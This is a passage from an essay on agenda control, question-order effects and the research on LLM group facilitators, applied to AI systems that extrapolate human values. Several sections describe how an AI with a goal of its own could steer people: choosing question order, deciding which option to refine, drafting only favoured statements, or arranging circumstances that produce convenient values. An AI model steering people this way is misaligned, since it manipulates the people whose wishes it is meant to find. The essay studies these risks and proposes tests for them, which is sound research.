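The limit in the first row assumes Euclidean preferences and sincere answers, and all four rows assume majority voting. A facilitator can also turn one kind of question into another. Dietrich treats a ranking as a set of claims such as "x is better than y", which must be logically consistent. Accepting some of these claims therefore commits a group to others, as it did for the committee that ranked its options in pairs.

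The priority-to-the-past rule would make things worse for Ana, Ben and Carla, whose four votes took them 6.9 units from the centre. If the group treats each majority's judgment as a binding claim, the four claims together imply that the final position is better than present practice. All three think the opposite, but the group would regard that question as already answered.

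## One person's answers: conflicting values and effects of order

So far the facilitator's power has come from disagreement between people. Ana, Ben and Carla each had a consistent ranking, and the loop appeared only in their combined votes. But Yudkowsky's extrapolation starts from individuals such as Fred, and one person can also have conflicting values.

### Three standards in one head

Suppose an AI asks Dana how it should allocate a scarce new medicine. It could let doctors pick the patients who would benefit most, sell the medicine to the highest bidders, or hold a lottery. Dana cares about welfare, liberty and equality, and she ranks the options differently on each.

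| Standard | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | doctors | sale | lottery |
| Liberty | sale | lottery | doctors |
| Equality | lottery | doctors | sale |

If Dana compares two options at a time and picks the one that does better on more of her standards, she picks doctors over a sale, a sale over a lottery, and a lottery over doctors. This is the earlier cycle with standards in place of voters, so the facilitator can again get any of the three results by choosing which pair comes first.

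The mathematician Kenneth May tested whether people choose like this in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). He asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first is better than the second on two of the three qualities, the second is better than the third on two, and the third is better than the first on two. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

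The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The group preferred the first partner to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. If each student had answered each question independently, with the same odds as the group, about 19 of the 62 would have given circular preferences by chance (0.63 × 0.92 × 0.53 × 62). So some of the 17 may have been counting qualities, while others may have had no settled view on the closer comparisons. Telling these apart would require asking the same students the same questions again.

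The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave the comparison its most general form in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991). He argued that a person with several conflicting considerations has to combine them somehow, and can then face the same difficulties that arise in combining many people's preferences. Economists and philosophers usually treat individual choice as well-behaved and associate such difficulties with collective choice.

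### What Dana can do that a committee cannot

The comparison holds only if Dana ranks the options on each standard and counts the standards without weighing them against each other. Most people can do more than that. Dana could, for example, score each option out of ten.

| Option | Welfare | Liberty | Equality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Sale | 6 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
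| Lottery | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 |

The rankings on each standard are the same as before, but the loop has gone. The lottery still does better than the doctors on two standards out of three, but by only 3 points each, while the doctors do better on welfare by 7. Totals always form a single ranking, so the order of the questions no longer matters. Committees find it hard to add up points in this way because nobody knows how Ana's 7 points compare with Carla's 3, whereas Dana can at least make the comparison within one mind.

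The result still depends on her weights. The sale wins if liberty counts double, and the lottery wins if equality does. A facilitator who cannot exploit a loop may therefore turn to the questions that determine her weights.

Some people cannot give weights at all. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), a paper on decision theory, lists three reasons. Two come from the philosopher Isaac Levi: a person may not have had time to reconcile her values, or there may be no single correct rate of exchange between them. London and Mohseni add that some ethical theories forbid the exchange. A Kantian, for example, may hold that putting a price on a person violates that person's dignity. The first reason matters most here because the facilitator usually controls the time. By hurrying Dana, the facilitator could leave her still counting her standards when an hour's thought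 would have let her weigh them.

Levi proposed that such people allow themselves any option that comes out best under at least one possible set of weights. For Dana, that permits the doctors, the sale and the lottery. It rules out handing the medicine to whoever comes first, if she scores that at 4 on every standard. The other three options average more than 5 on each standard, so at least one of them beats it under any weights. Levi would then have her use further values to choose among the permitted options. If she has none, the facilitator's order can still determine which of the three she ends up with, but it can't lead her to the fourth.

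If Dana's three standards had the same ideal points as Ana, Ben and Carla, four questions could take her as far from present practice as they took the group. But the group needed someone with the right to call another vote to reconsider present practice, while Dana only has to remember where she started.

If she notices a loop, she still has to break it, and the facilitator may influence how. Withdrawing any one of the three answers makes her consistent. If she keeps the first two because she gave them first, as under List's priority-to-the-past rule, the first two questions determine the result.

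Even where the comparison holds, the limits on agenda control may be weaker for Dana than for a crowd. A group's yolk tends to shrink as more people join, which reduces how far one question can move the group's choice, but a person with three standards always resembles a group of three. If Dana had two equally important standards, however, she would accept only changes that are better on both, so the facilitator could bring her to a compromise between the two ideal points but never past it. And if one standard outweighs all the others combined, it decides every question, whatever the order.

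### Thinking an option through

London and Mohseni think that reflection can change a person's values, including Dana's, while Levi treats it as a search for the right weights on fixed values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange they have found. Dividing it looks like a pure conflict, because whatever one gains the other loses, until they talk and learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

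London and Mohseni call it refinement when someone takes an option she has considered only in outline and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out. They assume that she does not expect refinement to make the option better or worse on average, since otherwise she should already have changed her opinion of it. They also assume that she thinks the two versions might differ in value. They prove that, under broad conditions, she then expects to gain by refining before she chooses. Suppose Dana values the lottery at 17, then finds that one way of running it is worth 20 and another 14. The average is still 17, but she can now choose the version worth 20.

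Refinement could remove Dana's loop. A lottery that gives sicker patients more tickets and lets anyone decline to enter might score 8 on welfare, 7 on liberty and 8 on equality. It would beat each of the other three options on at least two standards, so it would be a Condorcet winner, and it would also have the highest total.

But the facilitator may choose which option she thinks through. Suppose Dana considers the three original options equally good and equally likely to improve with thought, and the facilitator spends an hour helping her refine only the lottery. She will probably find a version she likes better than the doctors or the sale. If they had spent that hour on the doctors instead, she would probably have preferred the doctors. The facilitator has told her nothing false and has not argued for the lottery.

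### Voting among moral theories

A person can also be conflicted because she is unsure which moral theory is correct. Suppose Dana is 40% confident in a theory based on welfare, 35% in one based on liberty and 25% in one based on equality, and these theories rank the three uses of the medicine as her standards did. If every theory measured value on a common scale, she could multiply each theory's score for a use by her confidence in the theory, then add up the results. But some theories only rank options, and those that give scores may not share a unit.

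The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016) that a person in this position should treat the theories as voters, with votes in proportion to her confidence. Pairwise majority voting would give Dana the same loop as before, since any two of her theories outvote the third. MacAskill rejected such methods for a different reason, which is that becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower. He preferred the Borda rule, under which each theory gives an option one point for every other option ranked below it.

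For Dana, the sale then gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.10 points, the doctors get 0.4 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05, and the lottery gets 0.85. She scores all the options at once, so a facilitator can't change the result by reordering them, but can change it by leaving one out. Without the lottery, which came last, the doctors beat the sale by 65% to 35%.

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed a different voting model in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Dana imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and she does what the parliament would decide. The delegates bargain before they vote. In the version Newberry and Ord think best, the vote works as a weighted draw, so an option with 35% of the votes has a 35% chance of winning. This gives delegates for a minority theory some bargaining power.

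Deciding votes by chance also weakens a facilitator. Suppose the three theories have equal numbers of delegates who vote sincerely, and a facilitator holds the doctors back for the last vote, which would guarantee them victory under majority rule. When chance decides each vote, the doctors win with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9, compared with 1/3 in a single draw among all three options.

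Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach for AI as well. Their paper discusses arguments that we have no good reason to hold some of our values, because natural selection shaped them without tracking moral truth. They point out that even an argument that may be unsound can affect how confident someone should be in different moral views. In a parliament, it would therefore move seats from one theory to another, though a theory that Dana has never heard of would have none. Dale and Saad cite separate arguments of this kind against retribution, egoism and favouring our own species, so the choice of which to consider would also affect the seats.

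### The reporters question

All these models assume, as McKelvey's theorem does, that the answer to a given question is always the same. Survey researchers have known for decades that people often answer a question differently depending on which question came before it.

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses one of the best-known examples of an order effect. Interviewers asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be free to report from the United States, and whether American reporters should be free to report from the Soviet Union.

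| Share in favour | Communist reporters first | American reporters first |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters | 36% | 73% |
| American reporters | 66% | 90% |

Armstrong dates the answers to 1950, but that is when Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published them. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) dates the experiment to 1948 and gives the lowest figure as 37%, a trivial difference. The order effect is large enough that, if the group decided by majority vote, it would bar Communist reporters under one order and admit them under the other. The facilitator would not need a loop, a second dimension or a long chain of questions to change the outcome.

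The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People asked first about Communist reporters think about Communism, and many say no. At the second question, some of them feel that the two countries should be treated equally. According to Stark and colleagues, this happens only if people believe in equal treatment, like one party more than the other, and don't think of equal treatment until the second question.

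The second answer isn't necessarily better just because people have thought of something new, since treating both sides alike can mean admitting both or barring both. The people who started with Communist reporters moved towards barring both, and those who started with American reporters moved towards admitting both. By the end, both groups had heard the same two questions, and they still disagreed. The first answer had become a commitment that constrained the second, much as in List's model of linked claims.

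### How general such effects are

A single survey from the start of the Cold War would be weak evidence on its own. When the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the reporters experiment in 1980, they found a considerably smaller effect. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues tested two other classic question pairs on 25,640 people in 12 countries.

One pair of questions asked whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to contribute money to political campaigns. In 1947, 23% of Americans supported contributions by unions when that question came first, and 16% when it came second. Support for contributions by businesses was about 14% when that question came first and 24% when it came second. The recent surveys found the pattern that the evenhandedness explanation predicts. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where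 people favoured the unions, support for business contributions was about four to six points higher when that question came second. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people saw little difference between the two, the order made no significant difference.

The other pair concerned abortion. In 1979, 61% of Americans thought it should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. The figure was 48% when the interviewer had just asked about a likely serious defect in the baby. Support also dropped in 12 of the 14 recent samples, including one German sample where it fell from 80% to 60%. Researchers had explained the drop as a contrast, in which one reason looks weak beside a more compelling one, or as a subtraction, in which people assume that the second question leaves out the case they have just considered. Neither explanation seems to account for it, because it also occurred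 in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people did not find one reason much more compelling than the other. Education made no difference to the drop.

However, Kalton and Schuman (1982) report in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that many experiments found no order effects, even for questions on closely related subjects. In early results, the order effect for the two abortion questions also seemed to disappear when unrelated questions separated them. They advise researchers to ask about anything important several times, in different words and contexts.

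Question order also affects some people more than others. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith reexamined ten experiments and found that in eight, the effect was concentrated among people who had given particular answers to the earlier question. For instance, nearly everyone who would admit Communist reporters would also admit American ones, whatever the order. Among people who would not admit Communist reporters, support for admitting American ones was 40% when the question about Americans came first and 22% when it came second.

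In another of Smith's examples, interviewers asked about confidence in major companies either before or after questions about feeling alienated from society. Asking about alienation first lowered confidence most among people in the middle of the alienation scale, by 23 points, and raised it by about 11 points among the least alienated. Smith suspected that many people in the middle had no firm view and were easier to sway. He found only slight support for this, since they were no less educated than others and answered "don't know" no more often.

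Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, give a general account of how this happens by dividing answering into four stages: a person interprets the question, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgement from them, and gives an answer. An earlier question can interfere at any stage. If the abortion case is a subtraction, it would arise during interpretation. A facilitator who asks about posterity first, so that people go on thinking about their grandchildren, would be influencing what they recall.

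### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Most people have spent little time on the questions in these surveys. An AI extrapolating values would ideally use answers from people who had thought hard about them, and philosophers are the closest we have. Some philosophers argued that we can learn nothing about trained philosophers from laypeople's unstable answers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this the expertise defence.

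Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Critics could reply that the philosophers had answered hastily or had no settled opinion on those cases. So Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), with 497 people who held graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics.

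Each participant judged two cases in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In both, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. One case was Switch, in which a woman diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which she pushes a hiker into its path, or Drop, in which she pulls a lever that drops someone into its path.

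Participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a change from mildly good to mildly bad. The average for Push hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.2. The order also influenced whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the shares were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did.

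The researchers told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long and were less likely to treat the two cases alike, but the order influenced them just as much. Philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on these problems or a stable opinion about them, were influenced by the order no less than other academics. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, but the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

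The same experiment also tested the effect of wording. Participants chose between saving some people for sure and gambling on saving all or none. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options gave the number who would die, and 32% did when the options gave the number who would be saved. Answers to a second problem of this kind, with the opposite wording, moved towards the answers participants had given to the first.

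Order had less effect on philosophers' endorsement of principles. The Doctrine of Double Effect holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after one order of cases and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, which shows no clear effect of order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not compare the studies properly, because only 66 philosophers in the later one took part under conditions close to the original. The choice of cases did affect views on another principle. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

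Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople on five known biases. The ethicists were susceptible to some of them but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that people with enough expertise would resist order effects, though they could not find that level of expertise. The experiments give no reason to expect that reflection removes order effects, but they tested only a few minutes of thought in an online questionnaire, far less than the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky imagines.

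### Every pair in every order

A final answer can depend on the order of the questions for two reasons. The answers to individual questions may be fixed, with the result depending on which comparisons the facilitator leaves out, as for Ana, Ben and Carla. Or those answers may themselves change with the order, as the reporters' did. Asking people about every pair of options, in every order, and comparing their answers can distinguish the two explanations.

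| Answers to each pair | Final result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every order | Same in every order | The order has no power here |
| Same in every order | Depends on the order | Agenda control |
| Depend on the order | May or may not change | Order effect |

The three uses of the medicine form three pairs, which can be presented in six orders. An experimenter could assign people to the six orders at random, or put all six to Dana over several months. If she always prefers doctors to a sale, a sale to a lottery and a lottery to doctors, her answers are stable and she has a real loop. If she prefers the lottery to the doctors only after thinking about the sale, there is an order effect. Both can occur at once, in which case the answers differ between orders and some orders also exploit a loop.

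People sometimes give different answers for no reason, as some of May's students may have done, so the experimenter should also repeat the same order to see how much the answers vary. In Smith's example, the same order raised confidence in some people and lowered it in others, so comparing only the totals would understate how many people it had influenced. Ten options make 45 pairs, which can be arranged in more orders than anyone could try. With that many options, the experimenter can use a random sample of orders, as long as each pair sometimes comes first.

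When claims are linked, Dana may accept a conclusion only because she has already accepted the premises. Her answer then depends on the order of the questions, although her opinion of each claim may not have changed. The experimenter can detect this by also asking about each claim on its own.

If the person's answers are stable, anyone with a complete record of them can see the loop and the comparisons that the facilitator skipped. If the answers change with the order of the questions, no such record exists. The AI has a set of answers for each order and needs some further reason to prefer one set.

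### Values that no order reveals

Armstrong thinks there is often no correct set. He supposes that a few Americans in the reporters survey were firmly committed to press freedom or to national security, but that most were weakly attached to both, and the first question brought one of them to mind. He compares asking for their "real" values to asking whether Argentina "really" won the 1986 World Cup, which it did with the help of a goal Diego Maradona scored with his hand. He thinks such values are underdetermined, so neither 36% nor 73% is the true figure.

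The experiments partly fit this picture. People who would admit Communist reporters gave almost the same answer about American reporters whichever question came first, so they had a settled view. Order also affected judgments about Push much less than judgments about Switch. But participants who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that they had a stable opinion shifted their answers with order as much as everyone else did, so an AI cannot find out which values are settled by asking people.

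Philosophers can make their views consistent, but Armstrong doubts that this makes those views less arbitrary. When a generally accepted principle leads to a conclusion someone dislikes, she can accept the conclusion or revise the principle, and logic alone does not determine which she should do. Armstrong would therefore study how people revise their views, and not assume that the revisions lead to a fixed endpoint. His doubt conflicts with the hope behind extrapolation, that knowing more and thinking longer would bring out what a person wanted all along.

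If values depend on circumstances, a capable agent can change the values by arranging the circumstances. An AI whose task is to satisfy whatever values it finds would then have a reason to arrange circumstances that produce convenient ones. Armstrong does not think the AI could avoid this problem by ignoring circumstances, because without them the values are too vague to act on. Somebody has to decide how to fill the gaps, and he insists that this decision depends on values. For example, he answers the question of whether people's drunken behavior reveals their true values with "do you want it to?", and adds that people will probably decide this while sober.

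He expects the gaps to be widest for questions that nobody has yet faced, just as medieval people had no view on the lawsuits of later centuries. A very capable AI would raise many such questions, and people would have had the least time to form views on them before the first was asked.

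## What experiments with committees and AI facilitators show

Survey experiments measure how question order changes one person's answers, but nobody in them picks the order to get a particular result. Economists and political scientists began to study that kind of deliberate ordering in the 1970s, by watching small committees make decisions in a laboratory. In the last few years, computer scientists have given similar groups an AI facilitator.

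### Committees with a chair

To tell whether a chair has steered a committee, a researcher has to know what the members wanted. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) point out that this is difficult in real politics, because legislators may vote to build a reputation and their true preferences are hard to observe. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems by having members decide anonymously and, usually, paying each of them an amount that depends on what the group chooses. Someone who earns most from option A has a reason to want A throughout the meeting, so members' preferences are close to the fixed ones McKelvey assumed.

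The research on chairs began outside the laboratory, with the flying club that Grofman discusses. Charles Plott and Michael Levine were members of the club, which was to choose its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about the rest. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

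A few hundred fleets are too many to vote on in pairs at one meeting, so each vote on the agenda had to eliminate many at once. A vote on the number of aircraft, for example, would eliminate every fleet without the winning number.

The club chose the fleet that Plott and Levine wanted, but that could have been luck, so the two researchers then tested agendas on committees in the laboratory. They concluded that "[w]ithin a range of circumstances" it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know how wide that range was, or exactly why the agenda had so much influence.

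According to a follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the earlier experiments leave little doubt that an agenda that removes options step by step can largely determine the final choice. But they show this clearly only for committees whose members could hardly talk to each other. The lack of communication may matter because members who can talk could discover that most of them prefer an option the agenda is about to remove, and agree to save it. People whom an AI facilitator interviews one at a time cannot do this, so the facilitator's position is closer to that of the chairs who succeeded than to that of a chair in an ordinary meeting.

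Fischbacher and Schudy studied committees that made many decisions, with one person setting the order of the proposals. They looked for vote trading, in which members return favours by supporting each other's proposals. In a later version, a randomly chosen chair kept the role throughout while the other members changed. Chairs profited from manipulating the agenda, particularly when everyone could see how each person had voted. Open voting let members reward their supporters, but it also let the chair see who had opposed their favourite proposal, so members had more to lose by opposing it. A facilitator that records everyone's answers would always have this information, but could use it in the same way only if it had some way to reward or punish people.

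### Committees without one

Other experiments removed the chair's power to find out whether majority rule is chaotic by itself. Gary Miller (2011) explains in *Legislative Voting and Cycling* that if groups behaved as chaotically as the theorem allows, no one could predict their choices, even knowing exactly what each member wanted.

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott, reports experiments in which committees of five chose a point on a plane. Members earned more the closer the final point was to their own ideal point. Any member could propose a change, which passed if a majority voted for it. The experimenters assigned the ideal points so that some committees had one option that no other could defeat in a majority vote, while in the other committees every option could be defeated.

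Economists call the set of unbeaten options the core. When a core existed, it predicted the results better than the other theories that Fiorina and Plott compared. The results still clustered without a core, and were much more predictable than the chaos theorems had led many people to expect, although every point in the cluster could lose to some other point.

Fiorina and Plott also got considerably different results when they paid committee members much less. They therefore questioned whether we can learn anything about politics from experiments that give people little or no reason to care. The same doubt applies to an AI that asks people hypothetical questions about distant generations, since their answers have no immediate consequences for them.

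Most committees in this research make only one decision. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann had committees with fixed preferences decide repeatedly, using two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements of ideal points. Over the experiment, the results moved away from the core, contrary to earlier evidence. His results for committees without a core agreed with earlier research, which had found that decisions are not much less stable without one. So over a long series of decisions, a group may stray further from an unbeaten option than the one-off experiments suggest. A value-finding process would probably be such a series.

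In 2006, William Bianco, Michael Lynch, Gary Miller and Itai Sened reanalysed the classic committee experiments with a new method for calculating the uncovered set, the options that no other option covers. Most of the outcomes fell inside it. In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (2008), they ran new experiments with groups of 5 and 35. Outcomes overwhelmingly fell in or near the uncovered set, and moved with it when the experimenters changed the members' preferences. Majorities could still replace one outcome in the set with another.

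This finding is more reassuring for large groups with a small yolk, where it would mean that outcomes stay very close to the middle. An uncovered option can be up to 4r from the centre of the yolk, as can the outcome of a fixed list that starts there. For Ana, Ben and Carla, that is twice as far from the centre as their own ideal points. So a committee of three or five could stay inside the uncovered set and still choose an outcome that most people would call extreme.

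Outcomes stayed near the middle when any member could make a proposal, much as they did in the calculations with randomly chosen proposals. This clustering is consistent with Plott and Levine's results, because their committees had to follow an agenda that someone had designed.

### Moving money without a target

AI facilitators in recent experiments mostly guide a conversation rather than put options to a vote. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how such facilitators affect a choice that has no right answer. They asked 879 people in groups of three to help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. The facilitator was a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

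Each group did three rounds, each with three of the charities. In every round, members privately wrote down how they would split the money, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then wrote down a final split. Groups whose members were closer to agreement had more influence on the actual donations. Any two shares determine the third, so dividing a budget among three charities means choosing a point on a plane, as in the example of posterity and overruling people's choices.

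The 204 people in the first study tried three models, all with the same short instructions. The 675 people in the second study had one round without a facilitator and two with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one of those two rounds, Gemini summarised the discussion. In the other, it stepped in when it detected a problem from a list, such as people agreeing before anyone had given a reason.

The facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. Some charities did receive more or less money than they did from groups without a facilitator. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the AI watched for problems and 3.8 points less when it summarised.

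The effect on the donations was modest. A group gave each charity a share of one round out of three, and a third of the rounds had no facilitator, so the two effects together reduced the charity's share of all the money by about one percentage point. The charity received $712 of the nearly $6,300 that the second study gave away. If every group had counted equally, the reduction would be about $65.

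Nobody told the facilitators to take money away from this charity. The transcripts suggest that they did so by repeating what people had proposed. If one person suggested an unusual split, the AI might restate it in a summary, and the others then treated it as a serious starting point. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more. This mechanism differs from McKelvey's because it changes what people want. But the facilitator had some of an agenda setter's power, since it decided which of the group's proposals to bring up again.

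Parisi and colleagues call the steering results exploratory. They had planned their tests of agreement and of people's preferences among facilitators, and chose the number of groups to detect changes in agreement. With nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 possible comparisons, so one could easily look significant at the 5% level by chance. The reported shifts have p < 0.001, which would survive a correction for 18 comparisons. However, the test assumes independent observations, and three people who have just discussed a split are not independent. If the researchers counted each person separately, the result is less certain than it looks. A new study that named the charity in advance would test whether the effect is real.

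They also write that participants reported greater trust in the process under the conditions in which facilitators influenced the result. None of their survey questions was about trust, though, and the questions closest to it show almost no difference in the second study:

| Average per round | No facilitator | AI summarises | AI watches for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
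| Felt heard and understood (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Group worked together effectively (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality between members (variance in messages) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

At the end of the study, participants chose the AI as their favourite condition significantly more often than no facilitator, and many said that it had made sure everyone was included. However, the table does not show that people took part more equally. In the first study, Gemini wrote about 540 words per round, while the three people together wrote about 116.

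So no one could have told from people's approval that a facilitator was shifting the money. Parisi and colleagues draw a similar lesson for developers, who often train and select models by which answers people prefer. Their study had no human facilitator, so it cannot show whether one would have shifted the donations as much.

### Helping groups find the right answer

Other researchers have tested facilitators on questions that have a correct answer. They use a hidden profile task, in which each group member knows only some of the facts, and those facts point to the wrong option. The group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know. Groups often fail because they tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

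In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026, preprint 2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With all the facts counted, Eldoron scored 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0, but the facts each member held favoured Myloria. About a quarter of the groups had no help, a quarter saw a single message asking them to share information, a quarter had a human facilitator, and a quarter had GPT-4o as facilitator, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds. Including the human facilitators, 1,475 people took part.

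The AI got people to share more information, mainly by drawing out those who were contributing least. But neither the AI nor the human facilitators had a significant effect on which city the groups chose.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with 138 groups of three, who had to hire the best of three candidates. The facilitator wrote either to the whole group or to each member privately. Whenever someone sent a message, GPT-5 rated how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative because the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It stepped in only if a rating was above 70 out of 100. The AI did not know which candidate was best.

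| Condition | Groups | All three members chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 46 | 15 (32.6%) |
| Private messages to each member | 46 | 26 (56.5%) |
| Messages to the whole group | 46 | 26 (56.5%) |

Part of this improvement may have come from greater agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. A facilitator could therefore have raised the score by getting a hesitant third member to join two who were already right. More information sharing explains only some of the improvement. Members revealed an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the best candidate without a facilitator, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with group messages. Only the group-message average differed significantly from the average without a facilitator.

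The two experiments differ in group size, the AI model, the timing of its messages and the instruction to argue for alternatives, so we can't tell from them why one facilitator changed decisions and the other did not. But Córdova and colleagues show that an AI can change what a group decides without having the answer or casting a vote. When it argued against an early consensus, it also chose which alternative to raise. An AI that favored a particular candidate could intervene in the same way only when the group was about to choose somebody else.

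Researchers in this field usually think of such a facilitator as neutral. Alsobay and colleagues distinguish interventions in a group's process, such as managing who speaks, from interventions in content, such as recommending an option. They count imposing an agenda as a process intervention, and say that facilitators who intervene in process typically don't add judgements of their own. The distinction is sensible in most meetings, but Plott and Levine got the fleet they wanted by shaping the agenda, so keeping to process doesn't guarantee that a facilitator leaves the decision to the group.

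Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, let an AI learn how to facilitate. They started with 432 conversations in which an AI facilitator followed instructions the researchers had written. A language model read the transcripts and the participants' feedback and wrote its own rules for when to speak and what to say. Another model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, compared each new version of the rules with the previous one. The final version had 53 rules, of which 23 had no counterpart in the researchers' instructions.

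The researchers then used these rules in 462 live conversations with 154 new groups of three. The facilitator spoke about 25% less often than the earlier one, and participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking. These groups took part later than the groups with the researchers' instructions, and people were not randomly assigned between the two sets, so some of the difference could come from the participants.

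In one of the tasks, the group had to agree on a charity to receive a donation, and Liu and colleagues measured success by whether the group agreed. That measure would not show whether a facilitator consistently led groups to the same charity. This could happen by accident if the learning process rewards quick and pleasant agreement, since proposing a popular charity early might produce it. The shifts that Parisi and colleagues found are a reason to also record which charity each group chooses.

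### An AI that writes the options

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which charities, cities or candidates the group would consider. The Habermas Machine instead uses an AI to draft the options. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built it and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and open discussion.

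Each person in a small group first writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system shows the group the drafts with the best predicted rankings. People rank these and criticise the winner, and the AI uses their criticisms to write a new set.

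Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The most successful statements followed the majority but included the minority's views.

The order of comparison gives this system no power because it combines people's rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that considers every pair of options at once and picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Plott and Levine's method would therefore fail here. But people can vote only for statements that the AI drafted, and there may be many different statements that most of a group would accept. The AI in the experiment tried to write the one with the widest approval. If it had a goal of its own, it could instead write several drafts that all suited that goal and let people choose freely among them. People could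 limit this by criticizing the drafts and asking for what is missing, but the AI also decides how to respond to those requests.

Researchers have already adapted AI summaries to live discussion. The summarising facilitator in the charity experiment took a similar approach and reduced donations to the Global Fund for Women by 3.8 points. In 2025, Andrew Konya, Luke Thorburn and colleagues reported on using AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. In such a conflict, a small change in the wording of a shared statement could matter much more than a few dollars to a charity.

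### Testing a facilitator that wants to win

None of these AI facilitators had a preferred result or chose the order in which people compared options, so the experiments do not test the power that McKelvey's theorem describes. Parisi and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but their facilitators' effect on donations was unintended and probably came from influencing people's opinions. The best laboratory evidence that someone can deliberately steer a group through the agenda alone still comes from experiments with human chairs in the 1970s.

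A direct test would not be expensive. The experimenter could set payments in groups of three so that members' preferences form the cycle of freedom, equality and posterity, then secretly give the AI one of the three options as its target. If the first pair is chosen at random, the target should win in a third of the groups. If an AI could raise that to two-thirds, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level would require about 32 groups in each condition, fewer than the 46 that Córdova and colleagues had.

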